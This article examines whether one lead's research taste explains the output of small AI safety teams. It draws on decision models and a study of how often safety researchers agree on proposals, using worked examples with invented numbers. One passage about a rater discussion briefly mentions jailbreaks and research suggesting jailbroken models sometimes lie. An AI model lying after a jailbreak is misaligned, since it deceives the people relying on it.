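# One lead's research taste and the output of small AI safety teams

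## What research taste is and what the claim says

Research taste is the judgement that guides open-ended research decisions, such as which problem to take up, which experiment to run next, and when to stop. The phrase is common in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many teams in the field are small enough to rely on one person's taste. Most of its small labs formed around a single person's vision, according to *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which the training programme MATS based on 31 interviews in 2024. A team's lead is the person whose judgement settles its direction, whatever their job title. A common explanation for these teams' speed is that the lead's taste sets the direction, so nobody has to negotiate over it.

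### One lead, four researchers, thirteen weeks

A hypothetical team has a lead, four researchers and thirteen weeks to get from a question to a paper. This is an ordinary format. LASR Labs, a London programme, puts three or four participants under one supervisor for thirteen weeks and expects a paper at the end. AI Safety Camp runs online teams for three months, and each project lead proposes the project, picks the members and guides the work.

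Suppose the lead wants to know whether language models behave better when they can tell that someone is testing them, and she chose that question before the team existed. The four researchers don't vote on it, but they applied because they preferred it to the alternatives. The team therefore argues less partly because its members were sorted by interest before the work started. A team that hired first and looked for a problem afterwards would not get this benefit. LASR gives its participants more choice. They spend the first week comparing projects, then state their preferences, and the programme matches them into teams.

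The team spends the next two or three weeks exploring. It has to decide which models to test, what counts as behaving better, and how to make a test obvious or hide it. Perez (2024), in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, advises junior researchers to take the general direction from someone senior and do their own exploring a level or two below it, with prototypes that take a day or less. Suppose one researcher notices that a model's answers get shorter whenever the prompt mentions a date. This could be a clue or noise. He first decides whether to mention it, and if he does, the lead decides whether the project should pursue it.

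Execution takes up most of the time. Perez prefers to run an experiment overnight, read the results in the morning and build the follow-up during the day. At that pace, each researcher decides what to run next about five times a week and meets the lead once, for perhaps an hour. Over seven weeks, the four researchers make about 140 of these decisions, and the lead is present for about 28. Perez wants researchers to work this independently. He describes a strong collaborator as someone who makes choices between meetings that the supervisor would endorse, and who arrives with better next steps than the supervisor's own. The lead still makes the rarer decisions, such as whether to drop a stalled line of work or change the question halfway.

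The team spends the last two to four weeks writing. The lead chooses the paper's headline finding. The researchers discover which experiments they forgot to run, usually while drafting.

Under concentrated direction, one lead chooses the projects and the other researchers mainly carry them out. The researchers still make most of the decisions within a project, but the lead makes the few that are hard to reverse.

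In such a team, MATS calls the people who originate research agendas Connectors, those who run fast experiments within an agenda Iterators, and those who manage and support others Amplifiers. The founder of a small lab is typically a Connector, but the categories overlap. *Talent Needs* uses Perez as its central example of an Iterator, though Perez also sets direction for many other people.

### What taste covers

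Some writers use "research taste" narrowly. Wei's *Practicing AI research* equates it with coming up with or choosing a topic. *Research Taste*, a short entry on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, defines it as the intuition that guides people towards productive lines of inquiry.

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of AI models, defines taste much more broadly. *My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) describes it as the intuitions and judgements behind any project decision that has no obvious right answer. A companion post, *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), divides a project into four stages and describes the role of taste in each. Researchers use it to choose a problem during ideation and to decide which anomalies to pursue during exploration. In the stage Nanda calls understanding, where researchers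 test specific hypotheses, they use taste to design experiments that can distinguish between several explanations. In distillation, they use it to select the claim that is both interesting and defensible, and leave out the rest.

The wide definition is better for judging small teams, but it weakens the popular explanation of their speed. One person can supply all of a team's taste if taste is only problem choice. Under the wide definition, taste also includes the decision about the shorter answers and the 140 decisions about what to run next. A lead with four researchers cannot supply all of that alone, so the team's results depend on taste that the researchers bring or pick up. The lead can plausibly supply only the choice of problem and the decision to stop without their help.

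Nanda breaks taste into parts. Intuition is the fast feeling that an idea is promising or a dead end. Knowledge of the field is slower and more explicit. It covers how the models work, which techniques exist, and what each can and cannot reveal, so a researcher can say why an experiment would fail before running it. Strategic judgement covers which problems matter, what others have already tried, and what would count as a contribution. Our lead might have a hunch that models notice tests, know three ways of measuring it, and think the question urgent because safety tests are worthless if models behave well only during them. A colleague could argue with her over the urgency and check the three methods in the literature. The hunch is harder to examine because it is tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully put into words. A team that wants to benefit from it more or less has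 to let her decide.

He also lists conviction, which helps researchers persist through weeks when nothing works, but he warns that they tend to gain it well before their intuitions justify it. This is a problem for any team that lets one person set its direction, because it can take quite a while to tell from the outside whether a confident lead is right.

### Why the big choices get the slowest feedback

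Each of the four researchers might see the results of fifty overnight experiments in a project, and each result slightly corrects their sense of what works. The lead gets feedback on her choice of problem only once, at the end, and it is hard to interpret because the outcome also depends on execution. A good problem badly executed yields a weak paper, while a dull problem executed well yields a decent paper that nobody uses. LASR tells its applicants that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter. The lead also never sees the results of the projects she turned down. At four projects a year, she gets forty noisy data points on problem choice in a decade, fewer than one of her researchers might get on experiments in a single project.

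Nanda's own work shows how long the wait can be, even in a fast-moving area with dozens of people to learn from. By the time of a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he had been in his field for about four years. His MATS profile page, *Neel Nanda*, dates his growing pessimism about the field's more ambitious aims to the middle of 2024, roughly three years in. He presented his team's change of course in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk published in December 2025.

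Slow feedback makes long experience weaker evidence that a lead is good at choosing problems. Experience trains tactical taste thoroughly but strategic taste less. A lead can be superb at telling researchers what to run next and mediocre at telling them what to spend the year on, and people who see the first skill will tend to assume the second.

### Three statements inside one claim

"Small teams are fast because one person's taste sets the direction" bundles together three statements:

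1. One person deciding saves negotiation cost, the time and effort a team spends agreeing on what to do.
2. That person's choices are better than the group's would be.
3. The team's output is higher as a result.

People who make the claim tend to slide from the saving to the output as if the quality of the choices took care of itself. Some arithmetic shows why it doesn't. Let a team have 48 working weeks a year, spend *d* weeks per project deciding and *e* weeks executing, and let *h* be its hit rate, the share of started projects that turn out to be worth having done. Then

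projects per year = 48 / (*d* + *e*), and hits per year = *h* × 48 / (*d* + *e*).

The numbers below are made up, and the comparison is always with the group in the top row, which decides everything together.

| Team | Weeks deciding | Weeks executing | Projects a year | Hit rate | Hits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group decides together | 5 | 11 | 3 | 1/3 | 1.0 |
| Lead saves time, chooses worse | 1 | 11 | 4 | 1/5 | 0.8 |
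| Lead chooses better, saves no time | 5 | 19 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.8 |
| Lead does neither, work goes faster | 5 | 7 | 4 | 1/3 | 1.3 |

Each of the three statements can be true while the other two are false. The lead who saves time but picks worse problems finishes more projects than the group but fewer good ones. The lead who picks better problems has to spend five weeks persuading everyone, and the researchers then work slowly because they still have doubts. In the bottom row, the lead neither saves discussion time nor picks better problems, but output rises because the researchers can specialise instead of keeping up with the whole field.

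They are somewhat connected. If execution takes equally long either way, a lead who both saves time and chooses better must do better than the group. But a lead who decides in one week and has the 2/5 hit rate still does worse than the group if execution takes more than about eighteen weeks, which could happen if the researchers spend much of the project waiting for her answers.

The same formula shows how much worse a lead's taste can be before faster decisions no longer make up for it. If execution takes eleven weeks, a lead who decides in one week can have a hit rate a quarter lower than the group's and still match its hits. Faster execution changes that figure. In early 2024, Perez gave 70% of the weight in judging a collaborator to getting ideas to work quickly and 20% to driving the direction. A reader has since asked, in a comment on *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, whether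 that still holds when anyone with an AI agent can run a batch of experiments on an idea the day it is discussed. Employers may be reconsidering this too. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes the long-standing demand for Iterators as starting to shift, partly because coding agents lower the engineering barrier.

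Suppose agents cut execution from eleven weeks to three. The lead's team then finishes twelve projects a year to the group's six, so she can be right half as often as the group and still finish as many good projects. On those assumptions, faster execution strengthens the case for a single decider. But when experiments are this quick, the group can also run both ideas instead of arguing, which shortens its five weeks of deciding. We can't tell from this arithmetic which effect is larger in real teams.

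### What counts as output

Papers per year are easy to count, but they measure speed. Any team that starts projects quickly will look good by this measure, even if it is run by the lead in the table who picks projects badly.

Hit rate is closer to what taste is supposed to produce, but public records rarely show how many projects a team attempted. If a team abandons two projects and publishes a third, its hit rate is at most one in three, but an outsider sees only the paper. The hit rate also depends on who judges whether a project was worthwhile and when they judge it, and the lead who chose the project is not an ideal judge.

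Lasting value depends on whether other researchers build on the work over the following years, whether an AI company adopts the method, and whether somebody else would have found the result a month later anyway. A successful paper can still have little lasting value. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the people who decide what goes into a deployed model care whether a safety technique works, how it affects the model's performance, what it costs to run and how hard it is to build in, and that academics often miss the damage to performance. Lasting value can also be high when hit rate is low. A lead who backs long shots may fail on nine projects out of ten and open a new research area with the tenth, while a cautious group with a respectable hit rate may never open one.

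A finding that single-lead teams are more productive means little unless the study specifies what they produce more of. The claim is most plausible for speed, though it also matters least there.

### The costs, and the evidence for each part

Relying on one lead to set a team's direction has three drawbacks that won't show up in a count of this year's papers. Lead loss, meaning that the lead leaves, dies or is away for a long time, may stall a team that has never chosen its own problems. Nanda came to run his team because its previous lead stepped down a few months after he joined. Blind spots are errors or omissions in the lead's judgement that nobody on the team corrects, either because nobody notices them or because nobody thinks it is their place to object. Taste may also be hard to pass on to new hires, since so much of it is tacit. If so, the team can add people without improving its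 judgement.

Different parts of the claim need different evidence. Experiments that give groups the same task with and without a leader can directly measure the time spent negotiating, though an afternoon's task is very different from a thirteen-week project. Formal models can help answer whether the lead chooses better by giving the conditions under which one judge beats several, and so can tests of how well researchers rate ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals and then checked how far other researchers agreed. If experts disagree about which proposal is better, it matters which of them is the lead. But measuring agreement doesn't show who was right, which would require the outcomes of the projects.

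Publication and grant records provide evidence about output on a larger scale than any experiment could. However, good leads attract good researchers and more money, so a productive team with a strong lead may owe little to how it makes decisions. Natural experiments partly avoid this problem by using an outside event, such as an unexpected death, in place of random assignment. They show what collaborators lose when a leading researcher is gone. But they compare having that person with not having them, while the claim compares having that person decide alone with having them decide together with everyone else.

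Much of what people in the field say from experience has the same gap. In the comments on *Talent Needs*, its author guesses that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector achieve more than thirty Iterators would. That may well be right, and it is a good argument for having a Connector on the team, but it doesn't show whether the other six should get a say in what the team works on. Case reports and interviews can at least describe how a lead and a team divide decisions. They are also the main source on blind spots and on passing taste to new hires, because publication records reveal little about either.

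## What formal models say about one judge against several

Giving everyone a say in what the team works on takes time but may improve the choice. Several formal models describe one or both of these effects, so they can help a team decide how much time a better choice is worth. The models were built for software projects and firms and fit research groups imperfectly.

### The cost of talking to everyone

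A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five people have 10 possible communication channels and twenty people have 190. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) used this count to help explain why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. If everyone else talks only to the lead, the number falls to *n* − 1, or 4 for a team of five.

The count applies when each part of a task needs separate coordination with every other part, but two researchers who run the same test on different models may hardly need to talk.

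The time each channel takes also matters. Suppose every pair needs to talk for half an hour a week. In a team of five where everyone talks to everyone, each person spends two hours a week talking, or 5% of a forty-hour week. If everyone talks only to a lead, each researcher spends half an hour and the lead still spends two hours. In a team of twenty where everyone talks to everyone, each person spends nine and a half hours, almost a quarter of the week. The channel count is therefore a good reason for large teams to have leads, but it explains little about the speed of a team of five, where having a lead saves each researcher an hour and a half a week.

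Small teams probably lose more time to disagreements than to routine talk. Brooks favoured a "surgical team", an idea from the programmer Harlan Mills, in which one person, the surgeon, designs and writes the program and up to nine others provide support. The surgeon can settle a disagreement alone, whereas two equal partners have to talk it out or compromise.

While managing IBM's operating system OS/360, Brooks let a group of 150 programmers write its specifications instead of ten system architects. The architects had offered to do it in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed, while the programmers' manager said his group could finish on time. The programmers finished three months late, and Brooks estimated that the incoherent design added a year to debugging. This is one episode, told by the person who made the decision, and it concerns a product whose parts had to fit together.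 A research programme needs less coherence, since two experiments can rest on contradictory assumptions and both be worth running.

### Rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, started from the fact that people who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. An organisation's structure affects how these errors add up. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any single member can start it. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the comparison to committees of *n* members, at least *k* of whom must approve a project.

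Let *p* be the probability that one judge approves a project of a given kind, and let the judges' errors be independent. The probability that the organisation accepts the project is then

- *p*ⁿ in a hierarchy with *n* levels,
- 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ in a polyarchy with *n* members,
- the probability of at least *k* approvals out of *n* in a committee.

Each organisation has two such probabilities, one for good projects and a lower one for bad projects. In an invented example, 30 of 100 candidate projects are good, and judges are right 75% of the time about both kinds.

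| Who decides | Good projects started | Bad projects started | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 22.5 | 17.5 | 100 |
| Hierarchy of two | 16.9 | 4.4 | 140 |
| Polyarchy of two | 28.1 | 30.6 | 160 |

If a bad project loses as much as a good one gains, the hierarchy does best, with a net result of 12.5 against 5 for the single judge and −2.5 for the polyarchy. But if a good project gains three times what a bad one loses, the polyarchy does best with about 54, followed by the single judge with 50 and the hierarchy with 46. Sah and Stiglitz proved more generally that as the candidates get better, or the good ones become more valuable, a polyarchy improves relative to a committee, and a committee improves relative to a hierarchy.

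The popular explanation of small teams' speed compares a lead with a group that has to agree. A team could also avoid negotiation by letting each researcher start projects without asking anyone. In a field where one success makes up for many failures, that may work better than either a lead or a committee.

Sah and Stiglitz also considered the cost of evaluating projects. If evaluation were free, an organisation could make nearly perfect decisions by adding more and more judges. Higher evaluation costs favour hierarchies and polyarchies over committees, in which every member judges every project. Discussion takes additional time. If each of three members needs a day to explain a view, they take three days when everyone listens together and six when each member explains it to the other two separately.

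The model assumes that all the judges have equal ability, so it leaves out the main reason for wanting a particular lead. It also assumes that the judges share the same aims and communicate only a yes or a no. Real researchers may want different things from a project, such as first place on the author list, and they can improve a proposal through good discussion as well as approve or reject it.

### When three weaker judges beat a better one

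In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes on questions with two possible answers, one of them right. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

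If three peers are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. Their majority vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time, which is better than a lead who is right 75% of the time. Three peers who are each right about 67% of the time would match her. Three beginners at 60% would reach only 64.8%, so they would do better to let her decide.

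Most of the peers' advantage depends on their making different mistakes. Researchers who have read the same papers and trained under the same mentor tend to overlook the same flaws. Suppose all three share one judgement in a fraction *c* of cases and judge independently in the rest. The majority is then right with probability 0.784 − 0.084*c*, so at *c* = 0.4 it has lost its advantage over the lead.

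How often judges disagree indicates how much their errors overlap. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time disagree about 42% of projects if their errors are independent, and about almost none if their errors coincide. At *c* = 0.4 they disagree about roughly 25%. Measurements of how often safety researchers disagree, such as those by Baig and colleagues, therefore help show whether a panel is worth its time. If the most senior person speaks first and the others adjust, ten days of discussion may leave all three members with that person's opinion. Written votes before the discussion would preserve more of the benefit of having several judges.

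### A worked example

The next example combines time and accuracy, again with invented numbers. As before, 30% of candidate projects are good, the lead is right 75% of the time, and each of the three peers is right 70% of the time. The lead decides in 2 days, and the peers take 10. The team has 250 working days a year, does one project at a time, and does no other work while deciding.

Because most candidates are bad, the hit rate, meaning the share of started projects that are good, differs from accuracy. Out of 100 candidates, the lead approves 22.5 good ones and 17.5 bad ones, for a hit rate of 56%. The panel approves 23.5 good ones and 15.1 bad ones, for a hit rate of 61%. If the peers all make the same errors, their majority vote is no better than one peer's judgment, and the panel's hit rate falls to 50%. The table gives hits per year, calculated with the earlier formula but using 250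 days in place of 48 weeks.

| Days of execution per project | Lead | Panel, independent errors | Panel, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.35 | 3.04 | 2.50 |
| 65 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.67 |
| 120 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 0.96 |

The lead does better on projects shorter than about 95 days, and the panel with independent errors does better on longer ones. For each good project, the panel spends about 13 more days deciding than the lead does but starts 0.135 fewer bad projects, which saves about 13 days when projects last 95 days. The panel with identical errors does worse than the lead at every project length because it is both slower and less accurate.

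The earlier example lasts thirteen weeks, or 65 working days. At that length, the lead's advantage is about 3%, which is too small for any realistic study of research teams to detect.

The break-even point also depends on how evaluation time is counted. In the example, a team spends its 2 or 10 days once for every project it starts, as if it reviewed a batch of candidates together. Sah and Stiglitz instead count this time for every candidate. The lead approves 40% of candidates, so she examines 2.5 for each project she starts, which takes her 5 days. The panel needs about 26 days, and the break-even point moves from 95 days to about 249, roughly a working year. A team that discusses each idea separately and at length therefore has more reason to consider appointing a lead than one that ranks twenty ideas in a single retreat.

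Stopping early has a similar effect. If the team recognises bad projects halfway through and drops them, each mistake wastes half as much time and the break-even point doubles to 191 days. A team that is good at dropping bad projects therefore has less need of good judgement in choosing them. But if the peers can choose the next project while the current one is running, without slowing it down, the panel no longer causes a delay and does better at every project length.

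The lead's accuracy matters most. If she is right only 70% of the time, like her peers, the panel overtakes her at 35 days. If she is right 80% of the time, she beats the panel at every length. Her hit rate would be 50% in the first case and 63% in the second. Even an estimate based on forty results, a decade's worth at four projects a year, would be accurate only to within about fifteen percentage points either way, so she and her team are unlikely to know which case applies.

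### Six projects on one assumption

So far we have counted the average number of good projects. Two teams can have the same average and very different risks.

Suppose the lead from the earlier example starts six projects that all assume language models can tell when someone is testing them. The assumption has a 0.2 probability of being wrong, which would make all six projects worthless. A second team starts six projects on six unrelated assumptions, each wrong with probability 0.2. Both teams can expect 4.8 projects to survive, but the second team's chance of losing all six is 0.2⁶, or 0.000064.

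The lead's team is also more likely to have all six projects survive, with a probability of 0.8 against 0.26 for the team with separate assumptions. Someone who needs six results that build on each other might reasonably prefer the lead's bet, but a team whose funding depends on having something to show next year might not.

A shared assumption takes less work to check, since one experiment can test it for all six projects. If the assumption is wrong, a lead who runs that experiment first and accepts the result loses a few weeks instead of a year. The danger is greatest when nobody thinks to test the assumption. A panel helps only if at least one member doesn't share the assumption and says so.

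Ten teams with ten different leads can spread the field's risk even if each team puts everything on one idea, but less so if the leads learned their taste from the same few people. Succession can also make a team's output more uneven. Sah and Stiglitz's theoretical paper *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986) found that managers' quality varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. A team whose lead picks her own replacement may therefore go through long good spells and long bad ones.

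### How a lead's authority affects the researchers

The calculations above treat everyone's effort as fixed. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) studied how a subordinate's effort changes when a boss can overrule him. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows too little to judge a proposal will usually approve it, so the subordinate has real authority even though the boss keeps the formal right.

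In their model, applied to a research team, the lead and a researcher each look into the possible projects. The lead finds out which are good with probability *E*, and the researcher does with probability *e*. Raising either probability takes more effort. If the lead has formal authority, she picks her own favourite when she knows the options, and accepts the researcher's favourite when only he knows them.

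His search is therefore useful only when she hasn't found the answer herself. If his favourite project is worth *b* to him, he increases his effort until its marginal cost equals (1 − *E*)*b*, so he searches less the more she knows. If he has formal authority instead, he stops where the marginal cost equals (1 − *βE*)*b*, where *β* is the share of *b* that he would get from her favourite project. Since *β* is at most 1, he works at least as hard as before, and harder if he prefers his favourite project to hers.

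Some invented numbers show the trade-off. In this example, the lead's favourite is worth 1 to her and the researcher's favourite is worth 0.9 to her. Her favourite is worth only half as much to him as his own, so *β* = 0.5. His effort makes *e* equal to 1 − *E* when she decides and 1 − *βE* when he does. For simplicity, the example holds her knowledge fixed and ignores the effort she spends acquiring it.

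| Chance that the lead knows the options | Value to her if she decides | Value to her if he decides |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 60% | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.90 |

She does better to delegate in the top two rows, even though he always chooses the project he prefers. If she keeps the decision, she is worse off knowing the options 60% of the time than 20% of the time, because he responds by looking much less. She should keep the decision only when she knows so much that his contribution hardly matters. Aghion and Tirole similarly expect bosses to keep decisions in the areas they know best from experience, and to delegate decisions that matter little to them but a lot to the subordinate.

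This advice is awkward for research leads to follow. Their feedback comes mostly from experiments, so they may know most about the decisions they have no time to make. The high stakes of problem choice are a stronger reason for leads to keep that decision than their experience is.

Authority also affects what researchers tell the lead. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who can be overruled gains from helping his boss become informed only if *β*, the fraction of his maximum benefit that he expects from her preferred project, is greater than *e*, his own chance of becoming informed. Otherwise he would rather keep her uninformed and get his own project approved. A researcher who notices that a model's answers got shorter faces a similar choice. If he expects the lead to pursue the clue in a way he dislikes, he may follow it up quietly before he mentions it.

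These results hold only when the subordinate's job is to search for ideas. When the boss knows what good work looks like and only has to check that people do it, closer supervision increases effort. A lead could therefore check closely that her researchers report every failed run, while leaving them free to choose what to run next.

### The lead's hours

A lead who decides quickly can still run out of time. Suppose she takes 2 days to choose each 40-day project and then spends a fifth of her time on it while it runs. Each project takes 10 days of her time, so she can direct at most 25 in a 250-day working year, however many researchers she hires. One group of researchers finishes about six projects a year, so she can keep four groups busy. If she spends half her time on hiring and fundraising, she can manage two. Any further group has to wait for her or make its own decisions.

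Faster execution tightens this limit. Suppose AI agents cut a project from 40 days to 10, but the lead still has to read as many results and make as many choices, so each project still takes 10 of her days. A single group would then finish about 21 projects a year and use 208 of her 250 days. The earlier calculation, in which fast execution favoured a single decider, holds only while she has time available.

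Some overload can be useful. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best number of subordinates is always slightly more than the boss can comfortably supervise. She studies each person's options less closely, so they have more reason to develop their own. A promise not to interfere would be less convincing than overload, since she could break it whenever she had time. Urgency has a similar effect, because she is more likely to approve a proposal without examining it when a decision can't wait. Shortly before a conference deadline, a team may look as if one person runs it even though the researchers make most of the choices.

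Brooks saw that his surgical team would be too slow for the largest jobs. OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years. He calculated that ten excellent people would have needed ten years, even under very generous assumptions about their productivity. He proposed having many surgeons, so that a project of 200 people needed to coordinate only 20 minds. He also gave each surgeon a "copilot" who knew all the code, shared in the design and could take over in an emergency. The copilot adds a salary and takes some of the surgeon's time, but protects the team if it loses its lead, which pure assistants could not do.

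### When concentrated direction should win

The thresholds above come from invented numbers, but the models also yield predictions that don't depend on the exact figures:

- One lead should do best on short projects, and her advantage should shrink or reverse as projects get longer. It should also be small in teams that choose their next project while the current one is still running.
- She should help most when she is much more experienced than the others. If her colleagues are nearly as good as she is and make different mistakes, a vote should choose better projects.
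- If team members rate ideas separately and almost always agree, a panel of them should add little except delay. Frequent disagreement makes a panel more promising, but only if its members are right more often than not.
- Where one success pays for many failures, teams that let every researcher start projects should do better than teams that require agreement, and possibly better than teams with a single lead.
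- Teams under one lead should have more uneven results than teams whose members pursue separate ideas, even if the averages are equal. A study has to look at the spread of outcomes to find this.
- Adding researchers should raise output until the lead's hours run out. Beyond that point, output should keep growing only in teams whose researchers decide more for themselves.
- Researchers whose lead often replaces their ideas with her own should propose fewer of them, especially when they want different things from the work than she does.

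## Experiments on how well researchers judge research ideas

Measuring how often researchers disagree about ideas takes only some proposals and a few raters, so it is much easier than measuring how often they are right. The main study of safety researchers' judgement therefore measures agreement, and the studies that check judgement against results come from related areas of AI research.

### How often safety researchers agree

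TASTE, which the AI company Anthropic published in August 2026, was meant to test AI models against human judgements. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's four-month fellowship. An AI model inferred a question that might have prompted each one, then wrote new proposals to answer such questions. After several rounds of filtering, 45 questions remained, each with three proposals of roughly 250 words.

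Ten safety researchers from MATS and Constellation, a research centre for AI safety, rated the 135 proposals. They had between six months and four years of experience. They were told to judge like a mentor choosing a project for two fellows with four months and $15,000 a month for computing. They scored each proposal from 1, a typical idea from an AI model, to 5, an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. For each set of three proposals, they also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

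Four researchers rated every set. They first worked alone and had 90 minutes for five sets, or about six minutes per proposal. They then split into two pairs, which each spent an hour discussing their disagreements over the same five sets. Afterwards each researcher revised their own scores.

To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each rater's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two raters in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. They left out ties, so raters choosing at random would agree half the time. The number of comparisons is in brackets.

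| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

The first overall figure, 53%, is too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. The 68% covers only the fifth of judgements that raters still felt strongly about after discussion, though it is often compared with the 53% to show the effect of discussion. Agreement across all judgements did not rise. Discussion may have helped raters recognise which of their opinions others would share, without bringing their opinions closer together.

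Even the 68% depends heavily on one person, who supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons. That person agreed with the other pair 59% of the time before the discussion and 62% after it. The other six raters who still felt strongly agreed with the other pair in about 21 of 28 comparisons (75%). That is a large improvement on their earlier rate of about 52%, but 28 comparisons are very few.

The proposals were also more alike in quality than the ideas a team might start with. The filtering had removed most of the weak ones, and 72% of all scores were a 2 or a 3. Researchers would probably agree more often if the set included some terrible ideas, but a lead rarely needs help rejecting those. The hard choice is usually between several ideas that look decent.

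### What the 77% means

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues wanted pairs with a clear favourite, so they kept a pair only if one rater had strong confidence in both scores after discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. They also allowed pairs from different sets, and let no proposal appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that experienced researchers would choose the same proposal as the original rater 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested chose the same proposal as the rater 60% of the time.

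The paper describes the 77% figure as human accuracy, but it measures agreement. Baig and colleagues explain in their summary that the estimate approximates giving the two proposals to different people and choosing the one with the higher score. Using only researchers who scored both proposals gives 83%, but this check is possible for only 50 of the 92 pairs. Without the four proposals that appear most often, 52 pairs remain and the estimate is about 70%. A single rater's preferences determine 38 of the 92 labels.

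Researchers rarely had a clear favourite when they compared answers to the same question. Four raters compared three proposals in each of 45 sets, and only 19 of the 540 possible preferences combined strong confidence with a gap of two points. Members of a team choosing between several reasonable answers to one question are therefore likely to agree much less often than 77% of the time.

### What the raters disagreed about

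Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The last column below is an inference about what could settle each kind of disagreement.

| Main cause | Share | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems will behave | 23% | A small experiment, if one is possible |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | A decision about what the team values |
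| One rater misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| One rater didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% | A literature search or a better-read colleague |
| Both raters found the text confusing | 6% | Asking whoever wrote it |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | |

Better information about the proposal, the instructions or the literature could have settled 37% of the disagreements. Another 44% came from differences in expectations and priorities, which can persist indefinitely even between careful readers. In one discussion about jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), one researcher preferred a simple first study of whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces. The other thought this study lacked novelty and preferred a proposal that fitted with research suggesting that jailbroken models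 sometimes lie. They understood each other's reasons but kept their rankings, although the first researcher now considered the two proposals about equally good.

A lead can settle such a difference by deciding that the team will favour foundational work over novelty this year. A group could also decide this once and apply the decision to every later choice, instead of negotiating the same trade-off each time. Disagreements about how techniques will behave are harder to settle in advance because each project raises new ones.

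The percentages are approximate because a model assigned one main cause to each conversation summary, and a real disagreement can have several. For example, someone who expects a method to fail may also describe it as unimportant.

### Does low agreement favour a single decider?

If able researchers agree no more often than if they were guessing, they have little shared judgement for a long meeting to uncover. The result may depend on who argues best or who tires last. A lead who decides in an afternoon saves that time and, on this evidence, loses little by not seeking consensus. She may also apply the same priorities across projects, so that their results build on each other.

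However, this argument supports any quick method of choosing, since tossing a coin or letting each researcher pick a project also takes less time than a meeting. Low agreement shows that a group may struggle to find the best proposal, but it is no reason to think the lead has found it.

An excellent lead could be among the ten raters without her agreement rate revealing it, because a judge who is right 80% of the time will agree only half the time with a colleague who guesses at random, just as two guessers would. The raters' individual rates before discussion ranged from 45% to 61%, but each was based on only 12 to 53 comparisons, which is too little data to tell the raters apart.

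Researchers who agree 53% of the time could also be doing better than guessing. They would agree that often if each were right about 62% of the time and their mistakes were independent. A majority vote would then be more accurate than any one of them, by Condorcet's theorem. If their mistakes overlap, the same agreement rate means they are right less than 62% of the time, and a vote helps less.

Discussion also exposes errors that a lone judge would miss. Misreading was the main cause of about 22 of the 129 disagreements, and ignorance of earlier work caused about 12 more. A lead who makes such errors may reject a good project or spend three months repeating published work. She can avoid some of them, and still make the decision herself, by asking one colleague to read the same proposals. Discussions in TASTE took about twelve minutes per set, compared with ten days for the invented panel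 in the previous section.

It is less clear that discussion works better than averaging two people's scores. Baig and colleagues tested this in an appendix. Strong-confidence preferences from before the discussion agreed with the other pair 59% of the time. Averaging each rater's scores with their partner's gave 57%, while strong-confidence preferences after discussion reached 68%. Baig and colleagues conclude that discussion adds information the separate scores lack. They may be right, but the 57% figure comes from 44 comparisons and the 68% figure from 58, so the 11-point difference could easily be chance. The two figures also cover different judgements, because raters could change their confidence after talking.

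It is unclear why overall agreement did not rise if the discussions corrected so many misunderstandings. The members of each pair may have persuaded each other of a view that the other pair did not reach in its own discussion. Two people in a small team could do the same with their lead, and would then feel more certain without better grounds.

### When experts agree and are wrong

Agreement would be a useful substitute for correctness if experts who agreed were usually right. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested experts' predictions against known results. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for jailbreaking a model, and removed the results from the descriptions. They then asked experts to predict which idea did better on most of the benchmarks (standard tests) that the papers had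 used to compare them.

The 25 experts worked in natural language processing. They had written an average of 19 papers each, and about two-thirds had published on the topic they judged. Five experts assessed each of 45 pairs of ideas, spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote picked the winner in 22 pairs, or 48.9%.

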